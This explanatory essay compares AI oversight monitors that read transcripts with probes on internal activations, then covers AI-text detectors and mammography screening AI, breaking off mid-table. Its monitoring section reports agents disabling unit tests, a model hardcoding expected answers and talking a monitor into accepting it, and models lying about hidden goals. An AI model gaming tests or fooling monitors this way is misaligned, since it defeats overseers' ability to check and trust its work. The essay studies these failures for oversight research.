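# Should AI oversight tools imitate human reviewers or use signals humans cannot see?

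## What a monitor can read and what its alerts are for

An AI monitor is a tool that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal state and flags what needs attention. Developers use monitors because their systems produce far more text than staff could read, and because many of those systems now work as agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and carry out long tasks with nobody watching. A designer can build a human-imitating monitor, which reads the evidence a careful human reviewer would read and applies the reviewer's criteria. The most common kind is the text monitor, a language model that reads a transcript and judges it. Alternatively, the designer can use non-human signals, meaning evidence that a person cannot interpret unaided, such as the numbers a neural network computes internally. The choice affects what a monitor catches and what a person can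 do with an alert.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an agent that was given a half-written program and told to make all its unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) pass. The agent wrote a few lines that switched the tests off, and its reasoning included the sentence "This should skip all tests." OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to read the agent's reasoning and actions during training and flag such behaviour. An alert from this kind of monitor can include the sentence and the name of the file, so a programmer can decide in a minute whether the alert is right. If an activation probe, a small classifier that works on the agent's internal numbers, had run on the same session, it might have returned a score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe may be just as accurate, but a reviewer would have to search the transcript to find out what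 the agent did.

### Tokens, activations and written reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses the text so far and its fixed weights to compute long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. The last layer produces the logits, one score for every token that could come next. A token with logit z has probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all possible tokens' logits. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An ordinary reader sees only the tokens that the software picked.

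Some hidden numbers are easier to interpret than others. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that needs only word probabilities. The signal is the log-probability of "No" minus the log-probability of "Yes" when a model is asked "Did you respond truthfully?" A high result means that an admission was a likely reply, whatever word the model would have printed. A single activation has no such plain meaning, and getting anything useful from a few thousand of them takes a trained probe.

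Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is ordinary text, and on hard tasks it serves as working memory, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model has written, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues caution that the text need not contain all the reasoning, and that a harmful plan that takes little thought may never be written down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways in which reading a chain of thought can fail: the text may leave out what matters, contain it in a form that nobody can follow, or state it clearly to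 a monitor that still gets it wrong. It also warns that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which makes omissions the most pressing of these problems.

### Evidence, criterion and reason

People who call one monitor interpretable and another opaque may have any of three properties in mind: whether people can read the evidence, whether the monitor's criterion came from human judgments or from outcomes, and whether the alert comes with a reason. Some monitors are interpretable in all three senses. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two models that take a developer's written policy and reason about whether it applies to a message or a whole chat. People can read the chat, a person wrote the policy, and a reviewer can inspect the reasoning. But a monitor can easily meet the first two conditions without giving a reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked language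 models to read an agent's transcript and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A reviewer who received only that score would know no more about why a step was suspicious than one who received a probe's score.

A monitor can apply a criterion that people have put into words while using evidence they cannot read. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for the AI company Reflection AI that uses a model's activations to score every token it processes. In one harmful request, the score rises from near zero past the alarm threshold over 19 tokens. A reviewer can see where the score rose but not why. But the probe learned a distinction between attack and defence that people had already spelled out, because its training labels came from a language model that worked through a fixed set of questions about the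 company's cyber policy.

The criterion a monitor is trained on matters a good deal by itself. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 sessions in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved programming problems under prompts that permitted shortcuts. They labelled the sessions in two ways. One label marked any attempted shortcut, as judged by a language model from the final files (a human audit of 305 sessions agreed with 97% of the labels). The other marked only shortcuts that worked, so an agent that deleted one test and then failed another counted as harmless. They trained the same detectors on each label and measured how often a detector scored a session with an attempted shortcut above an honest one on the same problem. Guessing gives 0.5. One probe scored 0.998 when trained on attempts and 0.133 when trained on successes. The success-trained probe usually ranked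 attempted shortcuts below honest work because most of those in its training data had failed and were labelled harmless. A simple word-frequency classifier fell from 0.946 to 0.331, so using only readable files did not prevent the reversal. The gap was much smaller where the agent could not edit the tests. Outcomes can still be useful training labels when people care about the outcome itself, such as whether a patient turned out to have cancer. A monitor trained on them may learn a signal that no reviewer knew to look for.

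A monitor can also give a reason for an alert even when nobody can read the evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. During a safety test in which the Claude model had voiced no suspicion, the verbalizer produced "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic warns that such descriptions are sometimes wrong. In one example, the verbalizer cited the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. A confabulation is a fluent explanation that is false or unconnected to what it claims to explain. Legibility is how well a person can understand and check why a monitor raised an alert, so a stated reason improves it only if there is something to check the reason against.

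### From scores to alerts

Most monitors produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Coverage is the share of real problems the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a coverage figure means little without the matching false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues set their probe and a text monitor to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%. The text monitor is a text-only baseline, meaning it gets the transcript but no internal signals. Without such a baseline, nobody could tell what the internal signals add.

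Researchers often prefer to measure monitors by AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jiang and colleagues used a version of it. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors but can badly mislead anyone who has to run one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe ones, though Gao considers the test too small for firm conclusions. This can happen if, for example, eight of 100 harmless cases score higher than every bad case and the other 92 score lower. Each bad case then outranks 92 of the 100, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to sit above some of those eight, and therefore above every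 bad case. Long tasks add a difficulty, because each step is a new chance of a false alarm. Gao calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would flag 40% of harmless tasks.

The rarity of real harm causes more trouble than any of this. Suppose that a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and that its monitor has 90% coverage and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful conversations but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these 10,089 alerts is real, and a person would need about 840 hours to review them all at five minutes each. Perfect coverage would add only ten real alerts and remove none of the false ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave about 100 false alerts alongside the 90 real ones.

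In general, if p is the share of cases that are harmful, c the coverage and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is cp / (cp + f(1 − p)). *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee an agent's misconduct from its early steps, works through a milder case. If 8% of queries are malicious and a detector is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless queries, only 44% of its alerts are real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they contain far more misuse than any real service would meet. It recommends starting from the number of cases that human reviewers have time to examine.

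The consequences of a false alert depend on what it triggers. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, when AI companies monitor the agents they use internally, human reviewers examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide on a response. A quoted passage saves these reviewers time on each of those 9,999 false alerts. Reviewers are also open to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. Other alerts don't go to a person. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false positives may be useful where it is easy to discard the flagged action and have the model try again. A bare score of 0.97 seems enough for a retry but a poor basis for closing someone's account.

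### The case for each approach

The best argument for imitating human reviewers is that people already have policies, practice in applying them and ways of settling disputes, and a text monitor can extend these to more material than any staff could read. People can also inspect its mistakes. A reviewer can compare the quoted passage with the transcript, a user can contest the reading, and a developer can rewrite a policy that turns out to be too broad. FAR.AI's Deception Team, a research group that favours internal signals, acknowledges in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that language models bring broad knowledge of the world to unfamiliar cases, while a simple probe has none. But a monitor that imitates human reviewers also has their blind spots. It can judge only the text, and a plausible explanation can mislead it. The FAR.AI team built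 a model that wrote a test's expected answer directly into its code and then argued that this was reasonable. A small text monitor accepted the argument despite an explicit warning about this trick. Such monitors may also perform worse than the people they imitate. *PreAct-Bench* found that text monitors gave official-looking procedure the benefit of the doubt and judged steps one by one, missing the pattern they formed. Human annotators outscored every model once the researchers had dropped the weakest annotators.

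The case for non-human signals is strongest when the text gives a reviewer no way to detect a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, no reader could have told the two apart from the text, yet a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The FAR.AI team argues more generally that a model that keeps up a consistent deception probably has to represent the truth somewhere in its activations, and that a simple probe has no goals a deceptive model could appeal to. But a probe may track the wrong thing without anyone noticing. The FAR.AI team admits this possibility, and Jiang and colleagues ran into something like it. The probe that did best in their validation scored 0.987 on new problems of a familiar kind but 0.634, not far above guessing,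 in a different coding environment. They found this out because they had labelled cases to test it on. An operator without such labels would have kept receiving scores that looked much like the earlier ones, whereas a text monitor that failed in the same way might at least have left some bad reasons for a person to read.

Few people in the field think that a developer must choose between text monitors and activation monitors. Proposals for supervising AI systems that their developers do not trust use both, and the FAR.AI team would keep text monitors as part of the defence despite its doubts about them.

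## Detecting machine-written text from word probabilities

Word probabilities are among the simplest signals that humans cannot see. Researchers have tested them for years as a way to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. People can also try to judge this by reading, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Researchers also use the margin between a model's logits for rival answers as a baseline for predicting its behaviour, but a text detector applies logits to existing text.

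### Rank and surprise

The detector runs the text through a language model without generating anything new. At each position, it uses the model's logits to get the probability of each possible next token, then looks up the token that actually comes next. It records that token's rank (1 if no other token had a higher probability) and its surprise (minus the logarithm of its probability). Here are invented figures for the sentence "The train was late again", starting after "The" and treating each word as one token.

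| Word | Probability | Rank | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | 0.02 | 8 | 3.91 |
| was | 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 |
| late | 0.10 | 2 | 2.30 |
| again | 0.20 | 2 | 1.61 |

The surprises add up to 9.21, an average of 2.30 per word. If the writer had chosen "sulking" instead of "late", the model might have given that word a probability of 0.00001 and a rank of 5,000. Its surprise would be 11.51, and the average would double to 4.61 if nothing else changed. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise. The perplexity is 10 with "late" and 100 with "sulking", as if the model had been choosing among 10 or 100 equally likely words each time.

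The simplest detector flags any text whose average surprise falls below a threshold, because language models mostly produce words that language models rate as likely. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the effect in Czech with a small Llama model. Human-written passages from a national collection of news, non-fiction and fiction had an average surprise of 3.30, compared with 2.14 for GPT-4o's counterparts. But genre mattered almost as much as authorship. Human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40, and thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34. A threshold halfway between 2.14 and 3.30 would therefore flag the typical human-written Wikipedia article.

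### Comparing a text with its own rewrites

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, got around the lack of a fixed scale by comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself. Their score is

d(x) = log p(x) − mean of log p(x̃)

where x is the text, each x̃ is a lightly rewritten version, and p is the probability according to the suspected model. To make the rewrites, another language model blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps.

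The log-probability of a text is minus the sum of its surprises, so the late train sentence has a log-probability of −9.2. If three rewrites had log-probabilities of −9.8, −9.9 and −11.5, their mean would be −10.4. The score is the original's log-probability minus that mean, or 1.2. The sulking train sentence has a log-probability of −18.4. If one rewrite restored "late" and rose to −9.2, and two others had −16.9 and −20.1, the mean would be −15.4 and the score −3.0. The method is meant for passages of about a paragraph. In human writing of that length, the gains and losses from rewriting tend to cancel out, leaving a score near zero.

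Machine text scores higher because it tends to sit near a local peak, where almost any small change makes it less probable. The model drew each word from its own probabilities, so the text is full of words that it rates highly in those positions, and a substitute from a different model is usually less probable. People choose words for reasons unrelated to a model's ratings, such as what happened on the platform. Some of their choices are improbable, so a rewrite can easily make the text more probable.

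Mitchell and colleagues proposed the peak as a hypothesis and then confirmed it on news articles from four models. In a wider test on news from five models, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, against 0.87 for the best earlier statistic. On short stories, it scored 0.97 against 0.96. The method works best with probabilities from the suspected model itself, which ChatGPT did not supply at the time. It is also slow because it has to score many rewrites of each text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes a faster successor that no longer scores whole rewritten passages. Both methods give the user only a number, with no visible evidence to check.

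### What readers notice and what statistics notice

An earlier tool, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), coloured each word of a text by its rank in a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Machine text was mostly green and yellow. Red and purple words appeared about 2.4 times as often in human writing. In a test, 35 students saw five texts without the colours and then five with them, and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them.

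That gain should be discounted somewhat, because the students also had a short tutorial between the rounds and could have scored 60% by calling every text fake. Even so, GLTR turned a signal humans cannot see into something they could use. It showed readers which words were predictable, though not whether a machine had written them.

People needed the help because they are poor at noticing patterns that statistical methods detect, as Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) showed in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They generated passages with GPT-2 using three sampling methods, which are rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Untruncated sampling can pick any token, in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely tokens, here 40. Nucleus sampling picks only from the most likely tokens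 whose combined probability reaches a set share of the total, here 96%. University students who had worked through ten examples judged the passages, as did a classifier the researchers had trained on hundreds of thousands of texts. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Sampling method | Students' accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% |

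The students did worst on top-k text, where the classifier did best. A language model gives tiny probabilities to thousands of unsuitable words, and these add up. If they total 5%, a 100-word passage sampled without truncation will contain about five such words. Some will produce a contradiction or an absurd phrase, which readers notice. Top-k sampling excludes these words, so the text reads smoothly, but it also excludes rarer words that people use all the time. In one comparison, the 500 most common tokens made up about 80% of the opening tokens in top-k text, while human writing took at least 1,100 to reach that share. Few readers would notice that unusual words were missing, but a classifier can easily learn to detect it.

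Simple probability statistics did much worse than the classifier, which had learned from the texts themselves. A threshold on total probability was right 61% to 65% of the time, and GLTR's four rank bands were right only 52% or 53% of the time. Gehrmann and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.87 for the same bands. Ippolito and colleagues attributed the difference to the human texts. Theirs came from the kind of web pages that GPT-2 had learned from, while the GLTR test used children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts. Part of GLTR's success may have come from recognising genre. The trained classifier also generalised poorly, doing worse than guessing on untruncated text after training on top-k text.

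By 2025, some readers had become far better than those students. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from American publications and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Some of the machine articles were altered to disguise their origin. Five freelancers who often used chatbots for writing work labelled all 300 articles without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when it labelled a machine article as human. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance on a batch of 60 articles. They caught 57% of the machine articles, wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, and were nearly as confident as the freelancers.

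The experts had to explain each verdict. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, often as a list of words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came up in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. One expert noticed that every person quoted in an article spoke the same way. These are mostly habits of style that anyone who edits chatbot prose every day will have seen. The semantic errors that helped identify GPT-2's text were less useful with newer models.

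The near-perfect result is for the panel as a whole. One expert caught only 59% of the machine articles, and another wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. The researchers recruited four of the five experts because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer, so the result is better evidence about practised readers than about typical teachers. Among the automatic tools, only Pangram, a commercial classifier, matched the panel. Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of the machine articles, and Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, caught 67%, or 40% at a stricter setting that flagged no human articles.

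### False accusations and the missing reason

A detector that treats predictable wording as evidence of a machine is also more likely to flag people who write predictably. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had markedly lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was easier for a language model to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

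Suppose 1,000 such students hand in essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot. A detector that flags all 100 but has a false-positive rate of 61% would also flag about 550 of the 900 honest students, so roughly 85% of the students flagged would be innocent. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, so the exact rate may not hold for other tools.

An innocent student can do little to contest an accusation based only on a detector's score. Plagiarism software identifies a source, which a disciplinary panel can compare with the essay. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors cannot cite evidence in this way, so nobody can cross-check their results. The student cannot tell which sentences raised the score. Even GLTR's colours would show only that the wording was predictable, which is not misconduct. The student can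 offer indirect evidence, such as notes, drafts and earlier essays, but this helps only if the panel is willing to weigh it against the score.

Students have successfully challenged misconduct findings made after software flagged their work as AI-generated. The student ombudsman for England and Wales upheld one complaint because a university had not properly considered a student's evidence, including essay planning, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The university looked again and found no misconduct. In New York, Adelphi University penalised a first-year student in a programme for students with autism after Turnitin's software scored an essay as 100% AI-generated, according to the law firm LCW (2026). The student sued, and in January 2026 a judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason"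 and ordered it to clear the student's record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). The family told Newsday that it had spent six figures on legal costs.

A stated reason can be as wrong as a score, but the accused can answer it. When Russell's experts wrongly flagged human articles, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the writer had used a word such as "crucial" or "delve". A student accused of this could show that they used the same word in an essay from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

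### Whether the bias and the error rates persist

Al Ali and colleagues found a smaller gap than Liang and colleagues had when they ran the same essays through Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL essays still had lower average surprise (2.50 against 2.99), but within each group surprise had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores, so something else must have caused the remaining false alarms. In Czech, the non-native essays had higher surprise than the native ones. A limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less so, and Al Ali and colleagues suggest that errors matter more in Czech because its word endings are more complex. None of the three detectors they tested showed a consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech.

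A much larger study found that false-positive rates vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an English editing company, which employs one of the researchers. On about 105,000 manuscripts from before ChatGPT, four simple statistics, including average log-probability and GLTR's ranks, flagged at least 99.8%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%. The extreme rates reflect calibration as much as bias, because the researchers converted every detector's output to a common scale and applied a single threshold. They also had no manuscripts by native writers for comparison. Their most informative result is that editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate on the same manuscripts to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7%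 to 7.6%. More native-sounding English therefore does not reduce the risk of being wrongly flagged by every detector.

Commercial detectors have done much better in independent tests, at least on English. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises work by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, who found that Pangram had error rates near zero, while an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial tools on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). No false alarms in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 600 false alarms a year at a university that checks 100,000 human-written essays.

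These low rates hold only under certain conditions. The commercial tools were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, according to the University of Chicago's business school. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. But Pangram's rate was much higher when verdicts of "mixed" authorship also counted as positives, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when both mixed and less confident verdicts counted. Language matters even more. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a public detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. Probability-based detectors with thresholds set on Kazakh text kept false alarms to between 0.6% and 1.4%, but missed much of the machine-written text.

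Light AI editing raises a different problem, because people disagree about whether flagging the edited text is an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on human-written abstracts that AI had polished, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them. A university that bans all AI assistance may consider those flags correct, while a non-native writer who used a permitted tool to fix the grammar would consider them false accusations.

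The most accurate detectors no longer depend on a simple probability statistic, but a trained classifier's score is no easier to contest. Verdicts might be easier to contest if they came from language models that read the text and explain their decisions, though such models were unreliable until recently. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook compiled from their experts' cues. In its best result, GPT-4o caught 78% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models needed no guidebook. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram's latest version. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. The false-positive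 figure covers only English, so it doesn't show whether such models would be fair to people who write in other languages, such as Kazakh.

These models' explanations quote passages and interpret each one, much as Russell's experts did. Different models' explanations mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less on which piece had decided the verdict. Some of the stated reasons also had little effect on the verdicts. Nearly a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human-written texts cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. But when the researchers replaced every year with 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

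## Breast screening: software that marks what radiologists look for and software that learns from outcomes

A breast screening programme usually finds out whether its decisions were right, whereas a university that accuses a student of using a chatbot may never know. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her for further tests, and a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer. Missed cancers appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment. Researchers can therefore compare software with a second human reader and check both against later diagnoses.

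Breast cancer is rare enough among screened women that even experts raise mostly false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme. Radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in about six, so about 85% of recalls were false alarms.

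### Marking familiar features

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked features that radiologists already looked for, such as tiny calcium deposits and dense masses, and left the decision to them. Radiologists could usually see what had triggered a mark. But the software placed up to four marks on the average mammogram, and radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000 marks for every one that corresponded to a cancer.

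The software did well in early tests on selected mammograms but less well in everyday practice. Researchers tracked 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies went up by a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. By one calculation, radiologists recalled about 157 extra women for each extra cancer found. Coverage, which doctors call sensitivity, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, so this could easily have been chance. The harm was smaller in a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms described in NEJM Clinician, where the share of women recalled rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at facilities that adopted the software and coverage did not change.

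The software spread anyway, helped by extra payments from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and it cost the United States over $400 million a year. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists read about 626,000 digital mammograms, four-fifths of them with the software. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is automation bias, since radiologists in an earlier experiment were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the software had left it unmarked. This comparison is weak evidence that the software caused missed cancers, because it covers only some of the radiologists and they may have used the software on harder cases. The findings are much better evidence that the software did not help.

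The same kind of software looked more useful as a substitute for a second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women. One radiologist with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two radiologists without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

### Learning from biopsies

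Designers train a neural network on labelled images, adjusting it until its scores separate the cancers from the rest, so they do not have to list the features of a cancer. Transpara, the system in the main Swedish trial, learned from a collection with more than 10,000 annotated cancers. The annotations relied on biopsy results, and some marked places on earlier mammograms where a cancer had been visible but radiologists had overlooked it. A system trained only to reproduce radiologists' verdicts would have learned to classify those places as normal.

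Vara, the German system, learned from biopsies and later screening results, but also from human judgement, in the form of radiologists' reports and outlines that radiologists drew on more than 200,000 images. Both systems use images that a radiologist can read, and both can mark a suspicious region, but neither gives a reason for its score.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The AI software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists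 knew the score from the start but first looked at the images without marks. For scores of 8 or more, they then looked at the images with suspicious regions marked. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the alert was an obvious mistake.

Lång and colleagues deliberately used the radiologists' bias. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers.

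*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
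| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Coverage | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main measure, was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's formal aim of showing that screening with fewer readings was not much worse, but it does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

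The gain in coverage is hard to interpret because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, when two random groups of this size should have about the same number. The researchers counted interval cancers as the missed ones, so coverage in the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the remaining difference of 65. Others are probably cancers that the comparison group's next screening round would find, and some might never have caused harm. In situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, rose from 45 to 68. About half of that increase was high-grade disease, which is more worrying, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to account for all of the increase.

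Transpara's unexplained score sorted women well by cancer risk. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 208 of the 244 cancers found at screening were in the 7% of women with a score of 10. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. These counts somewhat overstate the score's accuracy, because two radiologists examined the high-scoring images and only one examined the others. Interval cancers are a fairer test, because symptoms can reveal them whatever the score was.

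All the reading took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Two kinds of help in Germany

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested a different arrangement at 12 sites with 119 radiologists. Vara tagged nearly 60% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they opened the images. Vara also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% of examinations with the most suspicious scores. Radiologists first read these without any alert. If they called one normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and they could accept or reject it.

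Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them and recalled 541, of whom 204 had cancer. Those 204 women accounted for 12% of all the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have flagged some of them. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The older American software had needed nearly 2,000 marks for each cancer. It could put several marks on one mammogram, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Radiologists rejected the alert for the other 1,156 women, and only longer follow-up can show how many of them had cancer.

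Radiologists could also overrule the normal tag. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 women with that tag to a consensus meeting, recalled 1,905 and found 20 cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Those 20 women would have received a normal result, but the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

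The study estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These figures depend on a large statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to clear the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before correction, recalls were higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. To correct for this, the researchers gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given who read them and whether they were tagged normal. Several checks supported this method, but MASAI's random assignment is stronger evidence. Some of the PRAIM researchers also work for the company that makes Vara. As in Sweden, much of the gain was in early disease. In situ cancers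 rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance.

### What radiologists do with wrong suggestions

The older software failed partly because of how people used it, and better software does not remove that risk. In a 2023 experiment discussed in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

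| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
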